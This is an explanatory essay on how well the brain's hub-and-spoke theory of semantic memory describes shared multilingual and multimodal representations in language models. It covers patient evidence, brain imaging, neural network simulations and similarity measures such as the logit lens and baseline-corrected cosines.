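# How well the brain's hub-and-spoke model describes language model representations

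## The two theories and what the comparison claims

Semantic memory is general knowledge about objects, people and words, such as knowing that lemons are sour, rather than memories of particular events. The hub-and-spoke model is a theory of how the brain holds this knowledge. Neuropsychologists in Britain and the United States developed it in the early 2000s, largely from patients who were losing their semantic memory while keeping most of their other abilities. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these models also bring different kinds of input together in one shared space, and named that space after the hub in the brain theory.

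How good the comparison is depends on what each theory claims and on what researchers mean when they report that two languages or two senses "share" a representation. They use the word for at least three different findings.

### The hub-and-spoke model

In the hub-and-spoke model, the brain spreads its knowledge of a thing over many regions, called spokes, and combines it in another region, called the hub. Each spoke handles one kind of information. *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components* uses the example of a steering wheel, for which separate spokes handle its turning action, its place inside a vehicle and its round shape. The hub combines these into the concept of a steering wheel. The theory places the hub in the anterior temporal lobe (ATL), the front part of the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain.

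Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, traces the model's spokes back to the neurologists Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert. More than a century ago, they thought of a concept as a web of linked memories from the different senses, so that the taste of an apple calls up its colour, its name and the way one peels it. They saw no need for a hub. Lambon Ralph adds one because features combine into concepts in ways that a list of features cannot capture. Coffee pots, for example, can be glass, porcelain or copper, so sorting vessels by material gives different groups from sorting them by use, and people need both groupings. He compares features to ingredients and the hub to a recipe, since croissants and buttered crumpets have the same ingredients and differ only in the recipe. He argues that a network with a single layer of feature units cannot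 draw the boundaries of such concepts, but that a network with an additional layer in between can.

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, implemented the theory as a small neural network. One layer of units represents visual properties, such as having limbs or being round. Another represents names and verbal statements, such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". A third, the semantic layer, connects to both and receives no direct outside input. To present a picture of a canary, the researchers switched on the canary's visual units and let activity pass back and forth until it stopped changing. Training adjusted the connections until the right name and statements came on in the verbal layer. The researchers did not assign meanings to the semantic units. Through training, these units came to represent related things with similar patterns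 of activity, rather than storing explicit facts about them. The similarities between patterns differed from those in either the visual or the verbal layer alone. When the researchers damaged the trained network, its failures were much like those of people with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease of the ATL in which knowledge of concepts fades regardless of which sense or task is used to test it.

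### The semantic hub hypothesis

The language models that Wu and colleagues studied are transformers, the standard design. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer revises every token's list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect whether the text is about rivers or money. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

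A model of this design could set aside a separate region of its number space for each language it handles. The semantic hub hypothesis is the claim that it does no such thing. On the account of Wu and colleagues, the early layers map inputs of every kind into one space, the middle layers compute there, and the last layers turn the result back into whatever language or format the output requires. Inputs of different kinds with the same meaning land near each other in this space. "Near" is a relative term here. Let w be an English sentence, w′ its Chinese translation and u an unrelated Chinese sentence, and write M(w) for the hidden state that the model computes for w. The hypothesis then requires that

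sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u)),

where sim is some measure of similarity. The same inequality can apply to an image and its caption, a sound and its label, or a sum in digits and the same sum in words, and Wu and colleagues report that it holds for all of these. They add a second claim, anchoring, for models with a dominant language, the one that makes up most of the training text and is usually English: the middle-layer states lie closer to words of the dominant language than to words of the input language.

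Wu and colleagues give one reason, in a single sentence of their discussion, why a brain and a language model might both have a hub. They write that both are "resource-constrained information processing systems", which makes a hub in each "perhaps unsurprising". MIT's news release *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) explains how a hub saves resources. Much common-sense and factual knowledge is the same across the world's thousands of languages, so a model doesn't need to store it separately for each one. The release also matches a model's initial layers to the spokes and its internal layers to the hub.

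Efficiency is a weak basis for the comparison. It would explain why a system reuses knowledge, but a system can avoid duplicates without a separate hub. Lambon Ralph's main argument for a hub in the brain is about coherence, since a brain could store every feature and still get the concepts wrong. If he is right, even a brain with unlimited storage would need something to do the hub's job. The two theories therefore describe similar structures for different reasons, and the case for the comparison has to come from evidence.

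### Measuring similarity in models and brains

For hidden states the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. For two lists of numbers a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions the raw figure is hard to interpret, since unrelated sentences may also score high, and this is why the inequality above compares a translation with a mismatch. In their main multilingual test, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs through several models, took the hidden state at the last token to represent the whole sentence, and subtracted the average cosine between sentences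 that do not match. They did this separately for each layer.

Cosines show that two states are close but give no hint of what they are about. For that Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that a blogger under the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer ends with a table O that has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying O by the last hidden state gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies this output step early, to the hidden state h at position t of some middle layer ℓ:

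p(token | h) = softmax(O h), with h taken from layer ℓ and not from the last layer.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to". If, to use invented scores, the English token "write" scores 3 at some middle layer and the Chinese token for "write" scores 1, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and the state is closer to English. The method needs no training, so the experimenter has little opportunity to influence the answer. But it always returns a ranking of vocabulary tokens, even for a hidden state that corresponds to no word. It also cannot compare English with an input type that has no tokens of its own, as with images in many models.

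Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the most common way to get comparable numbers from a living brain. The scanner tracks the oxygen in the blood, which changes over the few seconds after neurons in an area have been active. It gives one value for each voxel, a block of tissue typically a few millimetres across that contains a very large number of neurons, so differences among those neurons average out. Lambon Ralph points out that fMRI studies have often failed to pick up activity in the middle and lower parts of the ATL because of magnetic distortions and scans with a limited field of view. Data from these areas matter most for testing the hub-and-spoke model.

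To connect such recordings with a language model, researchers often fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus. People listen to a story in the scanner, and the researchers feed its text to a language model and use the hidden states as features. For each voxel, they find the weights w that bring w · x as close as possible to the voxel's activity when the hidden state is x. They then predict the activity for a held-out stretch of the story and measure how well the predictions correlate with the recorded activity. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) uses a similar approach to relate language models to the brain activity of native speakers of three languages. A high correlation means that the features and the voxel carry some of the same information. It doesn't show whether the brain and the model store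 that information in the same form, because the regression can stretch, mix and rotate the features to fit the activity.

Representational similarity analysis requires no fitting. The researcher takes a set of stimuli, say 100 words, and computes the distance between the brain patterns for every pair, which gives 4,950 distances. She does the same with the model's hidden states and correlates the two sets of distances. Voxel patterns and hidden states can be compared this way even if they have different numbers of dimensions, because the comparison uses only the distances.

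### Shared location, shared geometry, shared coordinates

These methods can disagree about the same data. For example, the meanings cat, car and horse could be points in a two-dimensional space. In language A, the first dimension represents being an animal and the second being a means of transport, so cat is at (1, 0), car at (0, 1), and horse, which is both, at (1, 1). In language B, the translations are at these points rotated by 90 degrees.

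| Meaning | Language A | Language B | Cosine between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| horse | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The rotation preserves every distance, so in both languages horse is 1 away from both cat and car, while cat and car are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Yet the cosine between each word and its translation is 0, as if they were unrelated, and the word for car in language A has a cosine of 1 with the word for cat in language B.

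Languages A and B have a shared location because they use the same two dimensions, which could be two voxels in a brain or two entries in one layer's hidden states. They also have a shared geometry because the distances between meanings are the same in both. They don't have shared coordinates, which would mean that a word and its translation produce nearly the same pattern and can be compared without first rotating one space onto the other.

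Representational similarity analysis gives the pair a perfect correlation of 1. The test that Wu and colleagues use detects no alignment, because the cosine with the right translation is 0 and the cosine with the wrong ones also averages 0 over the three words. A regression fitted to the positions of cat and car would recover the rotation, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and correctly predict (−1, 1) for horse. The claim that two languages "align" therefore means different things depending on which method the researchers used.

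Two languages can also share a location and little else. Suppose language C has cat at (1, 0), car at (1, 1) and horse at (0, 1). It uses the same two dimensions as language A, but cat is now closer to car than to horse, and the correlation between distances in A and C is −0.5. A scanner that shows only whether the region is active would not distinguish A from C.

Much of the older research on bilinguals established that their two languages share locations in the brain. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* describes a 1999 fMRI experiment by Illes and colleagues in which eight fluent English–Spanish bilinguals judged the meanings of words. Both languages activated the same areas of the frontal lobes and the left temporal lobe, and a direct comparison found no difference at the resolution of fMRI. Other studies of the same question found quite different results. *Common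 Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages* notes, in its discussion of different language structures, that languages can activate the same region and still be processed in distinguishable ways within it. This is why newer fMRI research looks at the pattern of activity across many voxels.

Separately trained models can be expected to share at most a geometry, since each develops its own arbitrary axes. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a recent preprint, claims that as models for text, images and other inputs become more powerful, their geometries converge on that of language. Its experiments cover 58 models, and it presents the semantic hub hypothesis as another account in which language is the endpoint. Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that different inputs share coordinates. They stress that they examine a single model and find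 that its representations of different inputs match without any transformation.

No voxel corresponds to any particular entry of a hidden state, so one cannot claim that a model and a brain share coordinates. One can instead ask whether a model has shared coordinates for two languages, ask separately whether a bilingual brain does, and compare the answers.

### Senses are not languages

The brain theory is about senses and modalities, so applying it to several languages extends it. In the network of Rogers and colleagues, all words enter through a single verbal layer. Lambon Ralph lists an elephant's name and verbal descriptions of it, along with its shape, colour and smell, as information that the spokes handle. This puts language on the spoke side, but the theory has no ready answer to whether Spanish has its own spoke or shares one with English. If they share one, the English and Spanish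 words for elephant might already converge there, before the hub plays any part. Similar brain activity for two languages is then poor evidence for a hub, unless pictures or sounds of elephants lead to similar activity in the same place.

The idea that bilinguals have one store of meanings for both languages comes from another field, psycholinguistic research on how bilinguals find words. *Selective deficit of second language*, a case study of a brain-damaged speaker of Arabic and Hebrew, says that current models typically assume a single store, at least for common words. Some researchers instead hold that concepts depend on the language.

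There is also some direct evidence that the two questions can have different answers. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* looked for brain regions that allow decoding across a bilingual's first and second languages (L1 and L2). In this method, a program learns to distinguish concepts using brain activity from one language and is then tested on activity from the other. When participants read words, decoding across languages worked in three left-hemisphere regions that earlier research had linked to meaning in L1 reading: a motor area, a region in the lower frontal lobe and one in the middle of the temporal lobe. It did not work in any of them when participants listened or spoke. A region can apparently allow decoding across languages in one modality but not in another, although a null result in fMRI is never strong evidence.

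The gap is wider still for language models. A text-only model takes in English, Chinese and computer code through the same kind of token and the same first layer, so by the brain theory's standards it has a single modality. The closest counterpart to the original theory is therefore Wu and colleagues' work on models that accept images or sound as well as text. Their multilingual experiments relate to the extension.

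### Five tests for the comparison

If the hub-and-spoke model describes language models well, it should fit them in more ways than the one that suggested the name. The brain theory makes at least five claims that researchers can check in a language model. Where those claims involve languages, researchers can also check them again in the brain.

1. Meanings converge across inputs. A picture of a dog, a bark and the word "dog" lead to similar states in the hub, and in the extension so does the word in another language. The inequality of Wu and colleagues is a version of this test. Converging on shared coordinates is a stronger pass than converging on shared geometry, and shared location alone hardly counts.

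2. The format favours no input type. Lambon Ralph used to call the hub "amodal" and now prefers "transmodal", but under both names he describes a go-between for all the modalities that belongs to none in particular. The semantic layer of Rogers and colleagues likewise has similarities of its own, which it copies from neither pictures nor words. A model could pass the first test and fail here, if everything converged on a space that is in effect English.

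3. The hub is a distinct part. In the brain it is a region that one can find on a scan, even if its borders are soft. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* separates two areas within the ATL: activity in one distinguished words for sights from words for sounds whether participants heard or saw them, while the other was sensitive to whether the word was spoken or written. Patients alone have not settled whether the two sides of the brain form a single hub or a verbal left half and a non-verbal right half, as *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* explains. In a transformer every input passes through every layer, so a distinct hub would have to consist of particular layers or units that do this work while others do not.

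4. Damage to the hub harms concepts across all inputs. Damage to a spoke looks different. Lambon Ralph gives the case of word-deaf patients, who have difficulty understanding a word when they hear it but know all about the thing once they read the word or see a picture. Losing part of the hub should leave no such way round. The harm should also be selective, because a blow that ruins grammar and arithmetic along with concepts would say little about where the concepts were.

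5. The hub works together with the spokes. Lambon Ralph complains that other researchers have recast his theory as one in which the ATL holds all the knowledge by itself, which he calls a false contrast. The spokes supply much of what a concept contains, and they go on contributing while a person uses it. The counterpart in a language model would be parts specific to a language or a modality that add to the meaning of an input, beyond carrying it into the shared space at one end and putting the answer into words at the other.

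## Why neuroscientists place a hub in the anterior temporal lobe

The first evidence for a hub in the anterior temporal lobe came from patients. In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three people with a progressive brain disease who were losing their knowledge of words and things but could still perceive normally and remember everyday events. Neurologists later named the condition semantic dementia. Evidence from brain stimulation, imaging and simulations followed.

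### What people with semantic dementia lose and keep

Rogers and colleagues report that people with semantic dementia have trouble naming pictures, matching words to pictures, sorting things into categories and drawing objects. According to Lambon Ralph, they also struggle to recognise things by sound, smell or touch, and to use objects. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) gives the example of a patient who may be unable to name an orange and may also not know to peel it before eating.

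Patients keep most of their other abilities. They have normal vision, do well on tests of spatial memory, know where they are and what the date is, and can repeat strings of digits of normal length. They struggle badly to find words, but their speech is otherwise fluent and grammatical. Yee, Chrysikou and Thompson-Schill, who are not part of the group that developed the hub-and-spoke model, describe a similar pattern, in which patients fail to identify objects and people, whether from pictures, spoken words or written words.

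Semantic dementia destroys concepts in general, even though the damage is centred on the front of each temporal lobe. Wernicke and Meynert did not expect such a disorder. They thought a concept was a web of links between the senses, so only damage across the whole brain could have this effect. Losing a single spoke can't explain the disorder either, because word-deaf patients can't understand speech but keep their concepts.

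Patients lose knowledge gradually, and specific facts go before general ones. A patient may call a dog an animal, or use "dog" for pigs, goats and sheep as well. Knowledge of familiar and typical things lasts longest. Patients also do worse with words than with pictures, which seems to conflict with the idea of a hub that serves all inputs alike. Lambon Ralph replies that the tasks make different demands on the same damaged hub. A word's sound has an arbitrary relation to its meaning, whereas a picture of an animal shows some of what the animal is like. He adds that patients' performance rarely differs between categories, such as animals and tools, once researchers match the items for familiarity and typicality. Patients do keep an understanding of quantities, which he attributes to the parietal lobe. These replies are plausible, but they weaken the prediction from equal impairment across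 all kinds of input to some impairment in each.

Neuroscientists also can't tell from a degenerative disease alone exactly which part of the ATL is critical, because the tissue loss spreads. It is worst at the tip and on the lower outer side. Other conditions that damage the ATL, such as Alzheimer's disease, head injury and surgery, cause milder semantic problems and usually harm memory, attention or language too. Damage to one side alone rarely has severe consequences. This helps explain why neurologists overlooked the area for so long, since they based the classical theories of language loss on a kind of stroke that seldom damages both ATLs.

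### Magnetic stimulation of healthy people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets researchers interfere with a chosen spot in a healthy brain. A coil held against the scalp sends out magnetic pulses that induce small electric currents in the cortex below. A series of pulses can make that patch of cortex work less efficiently for several minutes. Researchers then compare how quickly people respond with and without the interference.

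Lambon Ralph describes an experiment that targeted both the hub and a spoke, using the same people and test materials. Participants named animals, man-made things that people handle, and man-made things that they don't. Pulses to the ATL slowed naming by a similar amount in all three categories. Pulses to the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe that helps to control how we handle objects, slowed only the naming of things that people handle. If the pulses had merely distracted people, they would have slowed all naming at both sites, and pulses to the ATL would have affected one category most if the ATL were a store for that category.

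The ATL's role also seems specific to meaning, because equally difficult judgements about numbers or unfamiliar shapes do not appear to involve the same areas. However, slower naming is a much milder effect than losing a concept. The coil also reaches only cortex near the skull, so it can disrupt the outer side of the ATL but barely affects its underside.

### Separating the input from the concept

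Researchers can use imaging and direct recordings to test whether the ATL responds to the form of an input or to its meaning. One way is to vary the input while keeping the type of task the same. In the studies that Lambon Ralph summarises, the ATL was active in semantic tasks whether people received words, pictures or sounds.

Another way is to keep the input the same and change the question. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe a study of people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside the temporal pole, the very front of the ATL, and in the cortex around it. The patients watched 1,167-millisecond videos of a man or a woman dragging or grasping an object. They judged the actor's sex in one task and the action in the other, and got 97% right in both. The temporal pole responded for less than 150 milliseconds, however long the picture stayed on, and its response depended on the task. Because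 the videos were the same in both tasks, the difference must come from what the patients were trying to judge.

The reason for this difference is less certain. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga treat "male" and "female" as concepts that combine several cues, such as the face and the hand, and the distinction between dragging and grasping as one the parietal lobe can make without concepts. But the difference could also arise because the first task is about people and the second isn't. The analysis covered only the right hemisphere, and according to the same review, social concepts often activate the right ATL more than the left.

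### Why ordinary fMRI misses the area

Early fMRI studies of meaning often found nothing in the ATL, which made the patient evidence look doubtful. The magnetic distortions that Lambon Ralph blames for this have a physical cause. An MRI scanner detects a radio signal from hydrogen nuclei that rotate in step with one another, at a speed that depends on the local magnetic field. The underside of the ATL lies close to air-filled cavities in the skull. Air and tissue affect the field differently, so nuclei within one voxel rotate at slightly different speeds and drift out of step, and their signals cancel. The signal that remains after a waiting time TE is roughly

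S = S₀ e^(−TE/T2*),

where S₀ is the signal at the start and T2* describes how long the nuclei stay in step. Researchers typically wait about 30 milliseconds, because the effect of blood oxygen needs time to build up. Suppose, with invented values, that T2* is 45 milliseconds in an area with an even field and 10 milliseconds in the ventral ATL. Then 51% of the signal would remain in the first area and 5% in the second.

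The uneven field also displaces the remaining signal, because the scanner calculates positions from frequencies. Researchers can correct this by scanning twice with the image encoded in opposite directions. The distortion shifts the same tissue opposite ways in the two scans, so its true position lies in between. This correction does not recover signal that has cancelled out. Researchers can keep more signal by shortening the wait before measurement or adding a second radio pulse that brings the nuclei back into step, but both reduce sensitivity to blood oxygen.

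Some fMRI studies can also miss activity in the anterior temporal lobe because their scans cut off the bottom of the temporal lobe or because they chose an unsuitable baseline. An fMRI result is a difference between two conditions, and many studies compared a semantic task with rest. People at rest tend to daydream, which also draws on what they know, so the subtraction can remove the activity the researchers are looking for.

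*The Ventral and Inferolateral Aspects of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Are Crucial* combines three methods using the same semantic task: tests of people with semantic dementia, magnetic stimulation, and distortion-corrected fMRI of healthy people. The results agreed closely and pointed to the lower and outer parts of the anterior temporal lobe, including the front of the fusiform gyrus. This agreement is strong evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. Stimulation involves no disease, and corrected scans can cover areas that the stimulation coil does not reach.

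The exact centre of the hub is still uncertain. Lambon Ralph puts it on the lower outer side, some way behind the tip, and warns that studies of the tip alone may find nothing. In the electrode recordings, however, responses were strongest at the tip and weaker just behind it.

### How a simulated hub learns and breaks down

The small network of Rogers and colleagues shows how damage to one shared layer could produce the symptoms of semantic dementia. At each time step, every unit i adds up the activity of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection:

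aᵢ = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ − 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ keeps the activity between 0 and 1. Because of the −2, a unit stays mostly off until its inputs add up to about 2, where its activity is 0.5. The weights store everything the network has learned.

The researchers based the model's training material on how people describe and draw things. When 20 people listed the properties of 62 objects, the lists fell into groups for animals, man-made objects and fruits. When eight people drew 64 objects, the drawings of fruits grouped with those of man-made objects, since both have few visible parts. The researchers then created 48 artificial objects with the same overall structure, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. They made each object by varying a typical pattern for its category, so some animals might lack legs, as snakes do.

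Each training trial began with a name, a description or a picture. The researchers held the matching input units fixed for three time steps, released them, and let activity circulate for two more. Over the next two steps they compared all the visual and verbal units with their correct values, then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. After 400 passes through the material, all of these units came within 0.05 of their correct values for every input.

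Objects that look alike and have similar descriptions push the weights in similar directions during training, so they get similar patterns in the semantic layer. Fruits show most clearly that this layer did more than copy its inputs. In the verbal patterns, fruits formed a separate group, slightly closer to animals than to man-made objects, and in the visual patterns they were mixed in with man-made objects. In the semantic layer they again formed a separate group, but much closer to the man-made objects.

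To imitate semantic dementia, the researchers deleted a growing share of the network's connections, repeating the damage 100 times at each of five levels. They compared the network's naming errors with those of 15 patients, who had named 48 line drawings in 57 sessions in total. They divided the sessions into four groups by accuracy, and deleting 10, 20, 25 and 35% of the connections gave the closest match to these groups. As the damage worsened, the patients and the network both failed more often to give any name. They also gave more names that were too general, though this increase was smaller. Wrong names from the same domain, such as one animal for another, first became more common and then rarer. Names from the wrong domain were rare throughout.

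Zebras and horses show how these errors arise. The intact network activates "has stripes" and "zebra" only when its semantic layer is in a state very close to the one for zebra. When damage lets the state drift out of that small region, the features that set zebras apart switch off. The remaining features fit a horse equally well, and activity passing between the layers then pulls the state towards horse. With heavier damage, the states for all the animals merge into one. The network can still produce the features that most animals share, but not the name of any particular animal.

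Patients usually find it easier to sort things into broad categories than into narrow ones. But if the hub places fruits near man-made objects, the reverse should be true of fruits. The researchers asked patients to sort pictures into living and man-made things, and then to sort the living things into land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. With fruits, the most severely affected patients scored at or below chance on the first task and made almost no errors on the second. The effect was even stronger in these patients than in the network. Results for written words were less clear, partly because few severely affected patients had taken that test.

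Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection, is harder for the theory to explain. It damages much of the same tissue as semantic dementia, but afterwards people often know less about animals than about man-made things, a difference that is rare in semantic dementia. Defenders of the hub point out that the infection damages the brain once and the brain then relearns, whereas semantic dementia keeps getting worse. When researchers damaged a hub network all at once and retrained it, it had more trouble with animals than with man-made things, because animals resemble one another more closely, while steady damage affected both categories. The gap between categories also disappears when patients have to tell apart breeds of dog or types of knife, which suggests that the difficulty lies in separating similar things.

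### Comparing architectures

Rogers and colleagues built their network with a hub, so their results could not show that a brain needs one. Every connection started or ended in the semantic layer, which was the hub, so any damage to the network affected it. In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) instead varied the network's structure and compared the results.

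In their review, Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe seven networks that researchers built. Some had only separate processing areas for each of three artificial senses, some had one hub for all three senses, some had several smaller hubs that each joined two senses, and some combined these designs. The networks had one or two layers of processing units, and some had shortcuts, which were a few direct connections between the sensory areas and the hub. All had the same number of units and connections.

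Each network received a concept's features in one sense and had to produce its features in a specified sense, either the same one or another. The three possible inputs and three possible outputs made nine tasks, and every network trained until it had learned them all. The researchers then compared how the networks, which now had the same abilities, represented the concepts internally. They used representational similarity analysis to check whether concepts that were alike across all three senses had similar activity patterns, even in a task that involved only one sense. For example, a good semantic system should represent a pear more like an orange than like a light bulb, even though a pear is shaped roughly like a light bulb.

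Networks did better with a single hub, more than one layer and shortcuts. Networks with smaller hubs that each linked two senses did worse, even when they also had a hub for all the senses, because information could pass between two senses without going through the shared hub. These networks therefore had less need to combine all their knowledge of a concept in one place.

This supports Lambon Ralph's argument that the purpose of a hub is coherence. Correct answers are not evidence of a hub, because networks without one learned all nine tasks. The result is limited, though, because Jackson and colleagues built a structure shared across the senses into the artificial concepts and scored the networks on how well they recovered it. They did not reward similarity to the brain, so the best-scoring network's resemblance to it supports the theory, but evolution may also have favoured short wiring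 or speed, which the score did not measure.

### Stored concepts and the control of their use

People know far more about a thing than they need at any one moment. In Lambon Ralph's example, playing a piano takes knowledge of fine finger movements, while moving it across a room takes knowledge of its weight and how to grip it. Semantic control is the set of processes that select the relevant knowledge and suppress the rest. According to *The Neural Processes Underpinning Flexible Semantic Retrieval in Visual and Auditory Modalities*, judging that dogs and cats belong together needs little control because the association is strong. Matching a pear with a light bulb by shape needs more control because one has to ignore the stronger link between a pear and an orange.

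The two jobs conflict because a stored concept should stay the same across situations, while a response should depend on the situation. In the simulations of Jackson and colleagues, each network received a task signal specifying which sense to answer in. Networks performed both jobs well when separate areas handled the task signal and the stable concepts. If the signal entered the hub directly, the representation of a pear could change with every question.

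Hodgson, Lambon Ralph and Jackson (2024) locate semantic control in a network of lower frontal and rear temporal areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, and separate it from the areas that represent concepts. This distinction rests partly on evidence from people with semantic aphasia, a disorder that can follow a stroke. They seem to keep their knowledge but have difficulty using it, and they may succeed with a concept in one task and fail with it in another. People with semantic aphasia and people with semantic dementia are both usually unable to name a picture of a tiger. Those with semantic aphasia often find the word when the examiner gives its first sound, "t", and often answer "lion" when the examiner misleadingly says "l". These cues rarely help or mislead people with semantic dementia, which suggests that they have lost the knowledge itself.

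Simulated damage produced a similar division. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *How does our brain help us understand and interact with the world* (2021), damaging Jackson and colleagues' best network in different ways led to problems like those after a stroke or in dementia. Anyone who damages a language model to look for a hub must also work out whether a wrong answer comes from a lost concept or from a failure to select the right part of it.

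### Rival accounts

Some researchers accept the spokes but reject the hub. Their distributed accounts, the modern successors of Wernicke and Meynert, hold that a concept is only joint activity in the areas for vision, sound, action and so on. Imaging gives these accounts considerable support, because thinking about how a thing moves or how one handles it activates areas that deal with movement or action. *An amodal shared resource model of language-mediated visual attention* describes an earlier comparison between a design that connects such areas directly and one that connects them through a shared resource.

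Defenders of the hub reply that their theory includes the spokes, so evidence for spokes cannot show whether there is a hub. They argue that semantic dementia can, because a purely distributed system has no single place where limited damage would harm every kind of knowledge. A critic could say that the ATL only relays signals between the senses, in which case its activity need not reflect meaning. But if similar concepts produce similar patterns of activity there, as the hub-and-spoke model holds, the ATL does more than relay signals.

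In a second group of rival theories, information from the senses comes together in several convergence zones rather than a single hub. Two simulations show how this could happen. In *Conceptual grounding of language in action and perception*, researchers trained a simulated cortex on words for objects and actions. Four areas between the sensory and motor regions, one of them in the ATL, came to hold similar numbers of cells for both kinds of word. In *A Neurobiologically Constrained Cortex Model of Semantic Grounding With Spiking Neurons*, such in-between areas held a larger share of each word's circuit than the sensory and motor areas that received the input directly. The researchers attribute this to the in-between areas' position, where signals from several systems arrive at almost the same time.

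In defense of the hub, Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga write that other areas also respond to concepts from several senses, but that damage to those areas does not cause the loss of concepts seen after damage to both ATLs. They attribute the role of the frontal areas to control. They also cite the poor results of networks with several hubs. This second argument is weaker because the smaller hubs in those networks each joined just two senses, whereas the four areas in the simulated cortex all connect to one another, so the comparison did not test that design.

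The angular gyrus, in the lower part of the parietal lobe, is the main alternative location for the hub. The neurologist Norman Geschwind and his colleagues argued that its connections make it ideal for storing the meanings of words. In imaging studies, it is more active for real words than for made-up ones, and for concrete words than for abstract ones. In a more recent proposal, the ATL acts as the hub first, and the angular gyrus takes over within about half a second after a person sees a word.

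Lambon Ralph points out that the angular gyrus often becomes less active during semantic tasks than at rest, and that the area around it responds to many other tasks, from grammar to attention. Its apparent preference for concrete words may therefore mean only that easy tasks suppress the angular gyrus less than hard ones. The difference reversed when researchers made decisions about concrete words harder than decisions about abstract words. These points weaken the case for a permanent hub in the angular gyrus but do not rule out a handover. Ordinary fMRI is too slow to test for a handover, but the electrode recordings are fast enough, and the brief responses in the temporal pole leave time for another area to contribute later. Lambon Ralph accepts that parts of this region may store some kinds of meaning while others help with control.

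The theory's supporters proposed the graded hub as a revision. In the original network, all hub units had the same role. In a close variant, connections are weaker over longer distances, so units near the visual layer contribute more to visual tasks and units in the centre contribute equally to all tasks. The ATL's wiring suggests a similar arrangement. Its upper part has stronger connections to hearing and language areas, its inner part has stronger connections to visual areas, and its lower outer side receives a mixture. This fits the division within the ATL that *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* reported.

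The revision makes the theory harder to refute, since a preference for one sense somewhere in the ATL no longer counts against it. The theory would still be refuted if the hub's centre favoured one kind of input, or if damage to that centre on both sides left understanding of one kind of input intact. A language model could now match the theory even if its processing changed gradually from input-specific to shared, as long as some part in the middle treated all inputs alike. The theory does not specify how several languages would divide up such a gradient. Finding out would require recording from bilinguals and comparing the patterns for translated words within the ATL.

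## Measurements and interventions inside language models

Researchers with a copy of a language model can read and overwrite every hidden state, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can check whether inputs with the same meaning produce similar states, and whether changing those states changes the model's output. Wu and colleagues did both with sentences, sums, program code, pictures and sounds.

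### Similarity above a baseline

To test their inequality, Wu and colleagues average over many sentence pairs and plot a difference D for each layer ℓ, which is positive if English sentences are closer to their own translations than to unrelated Chinese sentences:

D(ℓ) = average cosine of translations − average cosine of mismatched pairs.

Subtracting the second term corrects for a large component that all hidden states may share and that has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose that states have two entries, that the first is always 10, and that only the second depends on meaning. Two sentences with opposite meanings, at (10, 2) and (10, −2), then have a cosine of 0.92, so a high raw cosine doesn't show shared meaning here. A perfect translation would score 1, so D would be only 0.08. This small D doesn't indicate a weak effect, because the two meanings are as far apart as they can be in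 the only entry that depends on meaning. The subtraction also removes any effect of comparing English with Chinese, because the translation and the unrelated sentence are both Chinese.

*LinguaMap* (2026) reports raw similarities between languages. In Qwen-3-32B, a model from 2025, the similarity between English and Spanish or French was about 0.99 from layer 6 to layer 55. It was 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In the middle layers of BLOOM, an older multilingual model, similarities were 0.97 to 0.99, from which the paper concludes that the space hardly depends on language. These numbers can't support that conclusion without the similarity of unrelated sentences for comparison.

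### Sentences and their translations

Wu and colleagues ran their 5,260 English–Chinese pairs through four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture. After a complete sentence, the models tended to switch back to their dominant language, so the researchers added "This represents", or the Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence. All the sentences in a language therefore ended with the same words, which is another reason to subtract a baseline.

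Translations had more similar representations than mismatched sentences did in all four models, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. BLOOM showed the same pattern, so a shared space does not seem to require a dominant language.

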